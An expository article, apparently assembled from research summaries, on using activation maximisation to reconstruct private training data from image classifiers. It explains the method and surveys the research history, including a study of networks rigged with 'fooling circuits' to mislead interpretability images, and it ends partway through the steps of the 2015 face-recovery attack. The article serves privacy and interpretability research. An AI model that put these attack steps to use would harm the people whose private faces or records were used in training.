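# Activation maximisation as a way to reconstruct training data: what it recovers and where it fails

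## How the search works and what counts as recovering training data

Activation maximisation searches for the input that makes a chosen part of a trained neural network respond most strongly. A program changes the input step by step to raise the response, while the network's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced the technique in 2009 to see what the units of a network respond to. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares it to an older practice in neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from a cell in its visual cortex, and found that the cell fired for a bar of light at certain angles.

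Since 2015 privacy researchers have also used activation maximisation to attack networks. Companies and hospitals train networks on data they would never publish, such as faces or medical records, and may then release the network, assuming that this doesn't reveal the data. If the input that produces the strongest response turned out to be a training example, anyone with the network could recover some of that private data.

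### Changing the input instead of the weights

Most work on this question concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image x, represented as a list of numbers (3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels), and computes a raw score f_c(x), called the class output or logit, for each class c. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

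During training, a program shows the network labelled examples and computes the gradient of the error with respect to the weights: how much the error would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves the weights to reduce the error. Activation maximisation uses the same machinery with the roles exchanged. The program computes the gradient of f_c with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who brought the technique to large image classifiers, wrote the task as an optimisation problem of this form:

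maximise over x: f_c(x) − λR(x)

R(x) is a penalty on inputs that nobody wants back, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Simonyan and colleagues used the squared length of the image, ‖x‖², which is the sum of its squared pixel values. The search then runs as a loop:

1. Start from an image of random noise. (Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros instead.)
2. Run the image through the network, read off f_c(x), and propagate backwards to get the gradient of f_c with respect to every pixel.
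3. Add a small multiple of that gradient to the image.
4. Pull the image back towards the permitted range, by subtracting the gradient of the penalty, by blurring slightly, or by rescaling or clipping the pixels.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the score passes a threshold or the steps run out.

In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, for instance, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) clip the pixels after every step and stop after 300 steps.

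Step 2 can maximise either the raw score or the probability. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw score, because a search can also raise a probability by lowering the scores of all the other classes, and the images they got that way were poorer. Nguyen and colleagues are less sure that this was why the images were poorer. The gradient of a probability is the probability times a difference of score gradients, so at a random start, where each of a thousand classes might have a probability near 0.001, the steps are tiny. Maximising the logarithm of the probability avoids this problem. A drawback of the raw score is that it may rise together with the score of a similar class. An image that maximises "hartebeest" is likely to score highly as "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike.

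### Why the search needs a bound

Without the penalty or some other limit, the problem often has no solution at all. Consider a network of ReLU layers without biases. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then sets every negative number to zero, and no layer adds a constant. If the input grows by a positive factor a, every number that comes out of the first matrix grows by a as well. Setting the negatives to zero does not disturb this, because a positive factor never changes a sign. The same argument applies at each later layer, with a final matrix at the end, so

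f(ax) = a f(x) for every a > 0.

Multiplying an image's pixels by 1,000 therefore raises its score from 1 to 1,000, so a positive output has no finite maximum. Mahendran and Vedaldi make the same observation about networks without normalisation layers. With these layers, rescaling the image does not change the output, so the search does not determine the pixel range.

Adding biases to a ReLU network does not prevent its scores from growing without limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) includes a lemma showing that, as an input is scaled up, the network eventually behaves along that line like a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). If that function slopes upwards, the score grows forever. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions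 far away from the training data* that such classifiers almost always give high confidence far from their training data. An unbounded search can therefore keep raising the score by moving away from that data.

For the bias-free network with the squared-length penalty, scaling an image u of length 1 and positive score by a factor a gives the objective a f_c(u) − λa², which peaks at a = f_c(u)/(2λ) with value f_c(u)²/(4λ). For any λ, the optimal image therefore points in the direction with the highest score per unit of length, and λ only sets how far along that direction it lies. Bounding the length makes the problem solvable but doesn't bring the answer any closer to the training data. Hand-made image priors, such as penalties on rough texture, also change which image is optimal.

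### Two names, and three methods that are easy to confuse with this one

Researchers who study what networks have learned call the technique "activation maximisation", while privacy researchers mostly call it "model inversion", a term they use in more than one sense. The term was first used for an attack that did not involve images. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) recounts that Matt Fredrikson and colleagues first showed that someone with a model and some demographic details about a patient might infer a sensitive attribute of that patient. Their second attack, in 2015, produced faces by increasing the output probabilities of a face recogniser, which is activation maximisation. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) calls the 2015 attack by that name. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models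 Trained with Transfer Learning* (Oz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) treats the two names as synonyms when describing earlier attacks, but also uses "model-inversion" for turning a feature vector back into a picture.

The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) defines model inversion as any attack that uses a trained model and prior knowledge to recover training data or sensitive characteristics of that data. This includes attacks that don't search over inputs, such as a well-known one that trains a second network to map a classifier's outputs back to its inputs. It therefore seems best to use "activation maximisation" for the procedure and "model inversion" for the aim.

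Three other methods also produce images or text from networks, and each starts from something that activation maximisation lacks:

- *Inverting the activations of a given image.* The researcher already has the activations that one particular photograph produced, and looks for an input that reproduces them.
- *Attacks on shared gradients.* When several parties train a network together and exchange gradients, an attacker can look for an input whose gradient matches the one a victim has just sent, which comes directly from the victim's data.
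- *Sampling a generative model.* A language model or image generator produces examples by design, so an attacker can prompt it and check the output for copied training data, whereas a classifier outputs only scores.

Activation maximisation gets the finished classifier and the name of a class, and nothing that any single training example produced.

### Two levels of recovery

Suppose the search on a face recogniser returns a face, and a friend of the person recognises it. Whether the attacker has recovered training data depends on what the image shows. If it shows what all the photographs of that person have in common, this is class-level recovery. If it shows one photograph in particular, this is sample-level recovery, and only this kind reproduces a training example closely enough for someone to match it to the original.

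Shokri, Stronati and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) that model inversion produces only an average of the features that characterise a class. They considered face recognition a special case, where the average is recognisable because every image in a class shows the same person. To illustrate the ordinary case, they ran the attack on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, frog and truck. None of the ten resulting images showed a recognisable object. The best one, for the truck class, vaguely resembled the average of all the truck pictures.

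Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) argue in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that, to show a privacy violation, an attacker must learn more about the training inputs than about other members of the same class. A reconstructed face fails this test if it looks no more like the training photographs than like other photographs of the same person. In their example, a related technique applied to a gender classifier yields a generic female face, from which nobody could tell whether a specific woman was in the data.

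The criterion works well for deciding whether a method returns training examples, but it is less convincing as a definition of harm. If a class is one person and no picture of that person is public, a recognisable likeness reveals what they look like even though it matches no training photograph. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* points out that the distinction between characterising a class and recovering an example disappears when the class has only one training example.

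A search can also fail at both levels. In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) warned that model inversion can end up in a part of the input space that contains no training examples and produce a result that looks nothing like the class.

### How researchers measure it

The direct way to test for sample-level recovery is to compare each reconstruction with the training set. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) systematically compare ten attacks in *SoK*. They find the training image nearest to each reconstruction and average the distances. They also report coverage, the number of different training images that are the nearest match to at least one reconstruction, divided by the size of the training set. Coverage penalises an attack that returns the same good image many times. They also require as many reconstructions as there are training examples. An attacker may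 produce more and select among them, but may not use the training data to select.

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, match in the other direction, taking each training image and looking for its best reconstruction in a large pool of candidates. This suits their question of whether the weights contain the examples at all, but it uses the training images, which a real attacker would not have.

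For images, the distance is usually based on SSIM, which measures structural similarity by comparing brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. Two identical images score 1 and two unrelated ones score about 0. Haim and colleagues give scores above 0.4 as an example of good reconstructions. Elbaz and colleagues report DSSIM, which measures dissimilarity. Its common formula is (1 − SSIM)/2, so identical images score 0 and images with no structural similarity score 0.5.

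Both SSIM and coverage can mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a classifier on 20,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and attacked it with the 2015 search and with a version that penalises roughness and large pixel values. They judged both sets of results poor. Yet the average SSIM was 0.023 for the first and 0.346 for the second, which is not far below 0.4. The second score is presumably higher because a smooth blur matches the smooth parts of a face. Coverage favoured the plain search instead, at 54.8% against 6.8% for the smoothed one. Images close to noise can each be nearest to a different photograph, so high coverage means little unless the distances are also small. SSIM figures should appear alongside the pairs of images they compare.

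Most papers on model inversion report attack accuracy. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which is to train a second classifier on the same private data, run it on the reconstructions, and count the share it assigns to the intended class. This can at best establish class-level recovery, since a new photograph of the right person would also count as a success. It may not establish even that, because Wen and colleagues produced images that look like random noise but that the second classifier assigned to the intended class with a confidence above 0.9.

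### An example with four points

The search can work as intended and still miss the training data, as a small example shows. Suppose the inputs are points in the plane, with positive training examples (2, 1) and (1, 2) and negative training examples (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). The linear classifier f(x) = w·x classifies a point as positive when f(x) is above zero. The maximum-margin classifier uses the shortest w that gives every positive example a score of at least 1 and every negative example a score of at most −1, which here is w = (1/3, 1/3). All four examples lie exactly on the margin, because both positive examples score 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 and both negative examples score −1.

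Now run the search for the positive class. Both positive examples have length √5, about 2.24, so let the search consider only inputs of that length. This is generous, since a real attacker would not know it. Among these inputs w·x is largest where x points the same way as w, which gives

x = (√2.5, √2.5) ≈ (1.58, 1.58), with a score of about 1.05.

The search has found a point that scores higher than every training example. Its direction is halfway between those of the two positive examples, and it lies about 0.72 from each example.

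Starting the search from a real training example, such as (2, 1), does not help. The gradient is w at every point, so one step of size 1 leads to (2.33, 1.33), and rescaling to length √5 gives (1.94, 1.11), with a score of 1.017. The next step gives (1.89, 1.20) and a score of 1.029. The search moves away from the real example because other points score higher. Every starting point leads to the same blend, except one in exactly the opposite direction, so the attacker gets only one result for a class with two examples.

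Suppose instead that the positive class is the single point (1.5, 1.5) and the negative class is its mirror image. The maximum-margin classifier is again (1/3, 1/3), and if the search has the right length, it now returns the training example exactly, because this is the one-member class from above. The second problem is that different training sets can produce the same weights. These two sets do, and so would (3, 0) and (0, 3) with their mirror images, so no method could tell from w alone which set was the real one.

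The reason the search overshoots also applies to deep networks. Training requires each example to score high enough for its class, but not higher than its neighbours, so there is no general reason for a training image to sit at a peak. Close to any given image, a deep network's score is also roughly linear, as Simonyan and colleagues note, so the first steps of the search follow the same logic as in the plane.

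Other features of the example do not carry over. A linear score has one best direction, but a deep network's score can have many separate peaks, and the example does not rule out that one of them lies on or near a training image. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts often converge to similar pictures. One should not expect a literal average of the training images either. Averaging two photographs of dogs produces a double exposure, which a deep network may well score lower than either photograph. In the plane, the negative examples happen to be mirror images of the positive ones, so they pull w in the same direction. In general, w also depends on what the other class looks like, so even a linear classifier returns something closer to a contrast between the classes than a picture of one class.

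The biggest difference is how much the weights can hold. Two weights cannot encode four points. One of the networks that Haim and colleagues studied has about 4.1 million weights and was trained on 500 images containing about 1.5 million pixel values in total, so it has enough weights that they could encode the images. Haim and colleagues recover many of these images with KKT-based reconstruction, which searches for examples that would account for the weights and does not try to maximise any output. So when activation maximisation on a deep network returns a blend, the individual examples may still be in the weights.

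## The first images made from trained networks

Researchers searched over the inputs of neural networks almost thirty years before anyone used such a search to attack a network. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, used the procedure that finds a network's weights to find inputs instead. One example was to run a version of NETtalk backwards, so that a network built to convert spelling into speech sounds would give spellings from sounds. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, changed an input step by step until the network's output came as close as possible to a chosen target. They noted that the result depends on the starting point and recommended the method for examining networks.

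These searches aimed at a particular output. Activation maximisation drops the target and pushes one output as high as it will go.

### Hidden units in 2009

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to see what the units deep inside a network compute. This was already easy for the first layer, where each unit takes a weighted sum of the pixels, so its weights form a small picture, usually of an edge or a pen stroke. The weights of units in later layers don't form such a picture.

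One option was to look up the training or test images that activate a unit most. Erhan and colleagues saw two difficulties with this: nobody knows how many images to keep, or how to work out what they have in common. They then remarked that there was no need to restrict the search to existing examples at all, and wrote the task as

maximise over x: h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h(x) is the activation of the chosen unit and ρ is a fixed length. For a first-layer unit the answer is the unit's own weights, rescaled, just as the search in the plane returned the direction of w. So activation maximisation began as a way of leaving the training set behind.

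The researchers tried activation maximisation on two kinds of network. A deep belief net is a stack of layers that models the distribution of its training data, so it can generate new examples. A stacked denoising autoencoder learns to restore deliberately corrupted inputs. One training set contained 2.5 million distorted versions of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel images. The other contained 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels. The digit networks had learned without labels, so they had no class outputs, and the searches maximised the activation of hidden units in the second and third layers.

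Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine sets of random pixels and kept the image with the highest activation. After every step the program rescaled the image to the average length of the training examples, and it stopped when the activation hardly rose any more. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised the researchers, because the activation of a third-layer unit could easily have had many separate peaks. With somewhat larger patches, of 20 by 20 pixels, the starts no longer led to a single pattern, and they suspected that the earlier agreement arose only because the data were simple.

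Some of the third-layer images from the digit networks looked like "pseudo-digits", and some from the patch networks showed corners. Erhan and colleagues compared such images with samples that the deep belief net generated with one unit fixed at "on". The samples often looked like training examples, while the images from activation maximisation looked more like parts of images.

Bayes' rule, which they use to relate the two methods, helps to explain the difference. The probability that the unit is on, given an image x, is

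p(on | x) = p(x | on) p(on) / p(x)

Sampling draws images in proportion to p(x | on), so it mostly returns images that are common when the unit is on. Activation maximisation looks for the image with the highest p(on | x), which is proportional to p(x | on) / p(x), so it can select an image that is rare when the unit is on if that image is much rarer when the unit is off. Suppose the unit is on for a tenth of all images. An ordinary image has a probability of 10⁻⁶ among the images that switch the unit on and 2 × 10⁻⁷ among all images, so p(on | x) is 0.5. An odd image has probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 1.01 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p(on | x) is 0.99. Sampling returns the ordinary image a thousand times as often as the odd one, but activation maximisation ranks the odd one higher. Erhan and colleagues point out that the two methods agree if nearly all the probability in p(x | on) is on a single image, but they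 did not expect this to hold in general.

### Class outputs in 2013

Simonyan and colleagues moved the search to a network they had trained with labels, using 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection in 1,000 classes. Labels made the method more convenient because each class has its own output, so nobody has to guess which unit stands for "fox". They maximised a class's raw score, with the squared-length penalty, starting from an image of zeros. The network received photographs from which the average training image had been subtracted, so zero stood for that average, and they added it back to the finished picture.

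The images have some recognisable parts. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which repeated the experiment with small changes, mentions dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. The parts tend to repeat within an image, and a picture full of fox ears cannot be a copy of any ordinary photograph of a fox. Simonyan and colleagues described each of their images as showing the network's notion of a class, and as "not specific to any particular image".

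Three years later Mahendran and Vedaldi used better image priors to run the search on three ImageNet classifiers and got a similar mixture. For classes such as "tree frog" and "cheeseburger" they could easily pick out parts of the object, and sometimes whole objects, but the pictures were fragmented and scrambled. They took this as a sign that the networks can recognise objects even when their pose changes a lot or they are partly hidden. If a classifier gives a goose a high score however its parts are arranged, arranging them properly does little to raise the score.

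### Why a search without a prior ends in noise

Nguyen and colleagues also ran the search without any penalty. They started from the average ImageNet image with a little noise added, and followed the gradient of the class probability until that probability reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable. Nguyen and colleagues call them fooling images, a kind of adversarial example, which is an input built so that a model's answer differs from a person's.

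Nguyen and colleagues produced fooling images with an evolutionary algorithm, which doesn't compute gradients, and so showed that the gradient is not the source of the problem. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring image for each class, makes random changes to one of these images, and stores the changed image in place of the old one for any class in which it scores higher. In one version, each pixel changes independently. In the other, a small formula computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes. They tested a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94% and AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier.

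| Images | Classifier | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pixels, 200 generations | MNIST | 99.99% |
| Regular patterns, 200 generations | MNIST | 99.99% |
| Independent pixels, 20,000 generations | ImageNet | 21.59% |
| Regular patterns, 5,000 generations | ImageNet | 88.11% |
| Real photographs, all | ImageNet | 60.3% |
| Real photographs, correctly classified | ImageNet | 86.7% |

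AlexNet's median confidence is slightly higher for the patterned images than for real photographs that it classifies correctly. Independent pixels did much worse on ImageNet, although the algorithm still passed 99% confidence for 45 classes. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that the patterned images would be recognisable, because people using the same kind of formula, and choosing by eye which images to develop further, had produced pictures that both humans and AlexNet could name.

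Several things push the search away from recognisable images, including the number of pixels. AlexNet takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers. The score is roughly linear over short distances, so invisible changes to each number, made in whichever direction raises the score, can add up to a large gain. The score can rise without neighbouring pixels changing together, so the result can look like static.

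Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, offer a tentative hypothesis for why the static is so fine-grained. Natural images contain more energy in broad shapes than in fine texture. In the first layer of the networks they examined, the five filters for the broadest patterns had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest patterns averaged 5.4. To use both kinds of filter, the next layer may need larger weights on the fine ones to compensate for their weaker signal. Because the gradient passes back through the same weights, fine texture would then receive an outsized share of every step.

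The third reason is that, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a classifier estimates p(class | image) and doesn't need to estimate p(image), the probability that an image would occur at all. It divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, and the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part where the training examples lie. An image deep inside that region, like the odd image in the Bayes example, may get a high score while being far from all the training examples, because the classifier has no estimate of p(image) with which to lower the score.

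Fooling images contain information about the classes. Nguyen and colleagues found the orange of a starfish and the blue of water for "starfish", red stitching on a white background for "baseball", and a grid of buttons for "remote control". Once told the class, a person can often see why the image works. The search only has to produce features that distinguish the class, so it can leave out the rest of the object. When the researchers erased some of the repeated elements by hand, the network's confidence often fell a little, so the repetition had been raising the score.

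Some of these features come from the training data rather than being specific to one network. Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks of the same design from different random weights, then gave each the patterned images made for the other. In 64% of cases both networks assigned the same class, far above chance for 1,000 classes. But only 6% of the images got more than 99% confidence from both, so much of the confidence was specific to the network each image was made for. An attacker can't easily tell from a single image which features come from the training data and which are specific to the network.

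Retraining a classifier on its own fooling images does not reliably stop it from being fooled. Nguyen and colleagues added the images to the training data as an extra class, retrained, and ran the algorithm again. For digits, new fooling images still had median confidences mostly above 97% after 15 rounds. On ImageNet, one round lowered the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect that retraining worked better on ImageNet because patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. Training a classifier to resist small changes to its input has a much larger effect on what the search returns, as a later section describes.

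### Hand-made image priors

The other remedy is to leave the network unchanged and restrict the search. After 2013, researchers tried several hand-made image priors, each aimed at a particular defect. Yosinski and colleagues apply their priors as a small correction after each gradient step. Mahendran and Vedaldi add penalties to the objective and also shift the image during the search.

| Prior | What the program does | What it removes |
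|---|---|---|
| Length penalty or decay | Shrinks all pixel values a little at each step | A few extreme pixels that dominate the picture |
| Range limit | Caps the strength of each pixel | Scores that rise only because the image gets brighter |
| Gaussian blur | Mixes each pixel with its neighbours every few steps | Fine, high-frequency texture |
| Total variation | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels | Speckle, leaving patches of even colour |
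| Clipping | Sets pixels to zero if they are faint or hardly affect the score | Faint patterns in the background |
| Jitter | Shifts the image at random before each pass through the network | Patterns that work only at one exact position |

Each of these can also do harm. Too much decay makes the search fail altogether, and too much clipping makes the pictures harder to read. A range limit on its own tends to leave many pixels stuck at the maximum, so Mahendran and Vedaldi combine it with a softer penalty that takes effect before pixels reach the limit.

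Total variation needed a similar adjustment. Its penalty adds up, over all pixels,

((difference to the right-hand neighbour)² + (difference to the neighbour below)²)^(β/2)

With β = 1, a gradual change from dark to light receives the same penalty as a sudden jump of the same size. Concentrating the changes in isolated spikes was then the way to produce the desired network response with the smallest penalty. With β = 2, large jumps are penalised disproportionately more, which removes the spikes but also the sharp edges.

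A Fourier parametrisation stores the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and the program adjusts the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. If the program scales down the fine waves, a step of a given size adds less fine texture. Each image's score stays the same, so the peaks don't move, but the search takes a different route and is likely to reach a different peak. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert used this parametrisation in 2017 in what became a standard method for visualising networks.

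Researchers chose among these settings largely by eye. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of decay, blur and clipping, and kept four that complemented each other. They report that a viewer can guess the class from a set of such images in nearly every case. Making the pictures clearer can lower their scores. When Nguyen and colleagues added a mild decay to their search, the average confidence fell to 98.6%. With stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99%, although some of the images were clearer.

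How much these images reveal about the training data depends on how much of the improvement comes from the network rather than the priors. Mahendran and Vedaldi say that classifiers discard much of the low-level detail in an image, and that their priors are meant to put some of it back. The even patches of colour in a picture made with total variation are therefore not evidence about the training photographs. But a hand-made prior cannot supply everything. Yosinski and colleagues point to their images of beetles, which hold together over more than 100 pixels. The blur connects each pixel only to its close neighbours, so it could hardly have determined where a beetle's legs go in relation to its body. They conclude that a classifier's weights contain more of the structure of its training images than the fooling images suggested, and that earlier priors may have been too weak to bring it out.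 The argument seems right about the general shape of a beetle, but it doesn't show that the shape belongs to one particular beetle in the training set. It also suggests trying stronger priors, and researchers later used trained image generators as priors.

### The dispute over reliability

As the pictures improved, people began to rely on them to explain what a network does. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether this reliance was justified.

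Their first experiment deliberately made activation maximisation produce misleading images. They took Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and added a small group of units that they call a fooling circuit. One of these units is a classifier trained to tell photographs from the synthetic images that occur during a search. If the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the signal of the original unit, for instance one for feathers. If the input is synthetic, it passes on the signal of another unit, for instance one for doughnuts, so a search on the feather output produces a doughnut. The two kinds of input are easy to tell apart because a search starts from noise and never comes close to a photograph, and the added classifier was right 99.49% of the time. With such circuits on every class output, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

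A second trick needed no classifier, because synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues gave another network extra components that stay at zero until the activation exceeds any seen on photographs. This made the synthetic images for all 512 units of a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Few people would expect to meet a network rigged like this, so the test on an ordinary Inception-V1 is more important. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a synthetic image for a class activates the same units as photographs of that class. At each layer they compared activations by rank correlation, which measures how similar the order of the units, from most to least active, is for two inputs. They scaled the results so that 1 is the typical similarity of two photographs from the same class, and 0 that of two photographs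 from different classes. The synthetic images scored about 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, and their similarity to the photographs rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues were interested in explanation, but their result is also relevant to data recovery. A close copy of a training photograph would score about 1 at every layer, because the scale uses photographs as its reference, so images that score about 0 through most of the network generally cannot be close copies.

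The paper also contains a theoretical result about predicting a function from its extremes. Suppose someone knows the highest and lowest values of a function f and where they occur, and wants to predict f(x) for a new input x. Guessing the midpoint of the two values is wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule based only on this information can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, even for networks that come from ordinary training. Nor can any such rule reliably tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

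A function of two pixels shows why. Let both pixels range from 0 to 1, and let

f(x₁, x₂) = a x₁ + (1 − a) x₂, with a somewhere between 0 and 1.

For every such a, the maximum is 1 at (1, 1) and the minimum is 0 at (0, 0). But f(1, 0) equals a, which could be 0.01 or 0.99. If a training example lay at (1, 0), a perfect search would reveal neither its position nor its score. The guarantee holds only for very restricted functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

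The theorem concerns the worst case. It rules out a guarantee for an unknown network, but leaves open how misleading the pictures are for the networks people train. In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) make this point in reply. They argue that people find test sets useful even though two models can agree on every image in a test set and differ on the next one. This is a reasonable defence of the pictures as one source of evidence among others, though it doesn't restore the guarantee.

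Tagade and Rumbelow mainly try to improve the search for the image. They change the pixels directly because they found that the Fourier parametrisation gave images that were unrepresentative of the class. They first adjust the random starting image until the classifier considers all classes about equally likely. Then they maximise the class output with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, while randomly rotating, rescaling and shifting the image. They tried 125 combinations of strengths for these random changes on the class "goldfish", and chose the one whose image produced activations most like the average over 100 goldfish photographs.

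Tagade and Rumbelow tested the method on 11 other classes, comparing each synthetic image with the average activations of 100 photographs from its class. For Inception-V1, the synthetic images had a mean rank correlation of 0.56 over all layers, compared with an average of 0.50 for individual photographs of the same class and 0.40 for photographs of other classes. For ResNet-18, the figures were 0.54, 0.50 and 0.41. So an image from activation maximisation can pass a version of the test that Geirhos and colleagues devised, though this version compares images with a class average instead of with each other. The priors were also tuned to do well on it. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that they have no solution for fooling circuits.

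The synthetic images were closer to the class average than single photographs usually are, which suggests that they were not copies of training photographs. A copy should be about as far from the average as photographs normally are. That closeness is consistent with a prototype, which is what Tagade and Rumbelow set out to make.

In one of their examples, the prototype for "academic gown" prominently included a light-skinned face. They looked through the ImageNet photographs and found that light-skinned people were over-represented in that class. They also collected 50 new photographs each of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people in gowns. ResNet-18 recognised 72.5% of the first set and 60% of the second, but with sets this small, the gap could be chance. The finding about the training photographs doesn't depend on that gap, and is a modest case of class-level recovery.

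The latest contribution questions the idea of looking for a maximum at all. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that activation maximisation drifts away from natural images, and they include two recent refinements, MACO from 2023 and VITAL from 2025, in this criticism. They want a whole distribution of images instead of one best image. Among all distributions whose average score s is at least some chosen level, they take the one closest to the distribution p of natural images. The solution is

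q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where β sets how strongly the score counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To draw samples from q they use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step.

Part of their objection is that the highest point of a distribution can look quite unlike a typical sample from it. For example, if each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image of random noise follows a standard bell curve, the most probable image is zero everywhere, yet nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 388 from that image. Training photographs are samples, so even with a perfect model of natural images as its prior, a search for the maximum could end at an image unlike any photograph.

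In this proposal, Zhou and colleagues favour sampling, seventeen years after Erhan and colleagues found that samples looked more like training examples than maxima did. Their method would not be a straightforward way to recover training data, because the diffusion model supplies p. The realistic detail in a sample therefore comes from the photographs used to train the diffusion model, which may not be the ones used to train the network under study. Zhou and colleagues also have not shown that their approach settles the dispute. Their controlled comparison, in two dimensions, is with a hard cut-off on the score, which is more relevant to selecting existing images than to activation maximisation.

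### No one looked for the training images

The researchers who developed the method between 2009 and 2016 wanted to describe a unit or a class, and they judged the images by whether people could make sense of them. Erhan and colleagues said they had no objective measure for comparing their images. Neither they nor Simonyan and colleagues reported how far each image was from its nearest training example.

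Researchers who placed synthetic and real images side by side did so for other reasons. The software that Yosinski and colleagues released shows a unit's synthetic images beside the nine training images that activate it most, to help show what the unit responds to. For one unit, all nine were human faces, but the unit also responded to a cat and a lion. Nguyen and colleagues printed some of their evolved images beside a training image of the same class to show that a few resemble their target. They also judged by eye that the images from gradient ascent "do not look like images in the training set".

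These papers therefore don't strictly rule out that some search came close to a training photograph. Checking would have been simple, since ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class and a program can compare a picture with all of them in moments. But the researchers would have considered a match a poor result. Erhan and colleagues had turned to optimisation because single examples don't show what the inputs that activate a unit most strongly have in common, and the later priors, from blur to random rotation, all favoured images that would show this more clearly.

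## Recovering faces from a face recogniser in 2015

The 2015 attack that produced faces grew out of an earlier attack on a medical model. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied a model that recommends a dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on their genes, so the model takes genetic markers as inputs, along with age, height, weight and medical history. Medical researchers often publish such models but keep the patient records private.

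### Trying every value of one attribute

The attacker in this study wants to know which variant of a gene called VKORC1 a patient has. The attacker already knows some of the patient's other attributes and the dose on which the patient eventually settled. The attacker also has the model, the typical size of its errors, and figures for how common each value of each attribute is. There are only three possible variants, so the attack tries them all. If the gene is the only unknown, each variant v gets the score

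score(v) = P(actual dose, given the dose the model predicts with v) × P(v)

and the attacker picks the variant with the highest score. If other attributes are unknown too, the program adds up the scores over all their possible values.

The attack identified the correct gene variant for about 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. A model trained specifically to predict the variant was roughly five percentage points more accurate than the attack. For a second gene, CYP2C9, the attack did no better than guessing the most common variant.

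This approach cannot work for a face. The images in the later attack have 10,304 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^10,304 possible images, a number with 3,102 digits.

### The face attack step by step

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) used gradients instead of exhaustive search. The attacker has a person's name but no photograph of them, and has access to a face recogniser that returns a confidence score, here a softmax probability, for every person it was trained to recognise. Commercial face recognition services commonly returned such scores. In the main version of the attack, the attacker also has the network's weights and so can compute gradients directly.

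The search minimises a cost,

c(x) = 1 − p_name(x) + extra(x)

where p_name(x) is the probability that the recogniser gives to the chosen person. The last term is for outside information, such as a blurred photograph that the attacker wants to sharpen. In the main attack it is zero, so minimising the cost is the same as maximising the probability of the class. The program then works as follows:

1. Start from an image whose pixels are all zero.
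2. Compute the gradient of the cost with respect to the pixels, and subtract 0.1 times that gradient from the image.
3. Clean up the image, if the model requires it.
4. Go back to step 2, unless the cost has stopped improving over the last 100 steps, the score has passed a threshold, or 5,000 steps have gone by.
5. Return the image with the lowest cost.

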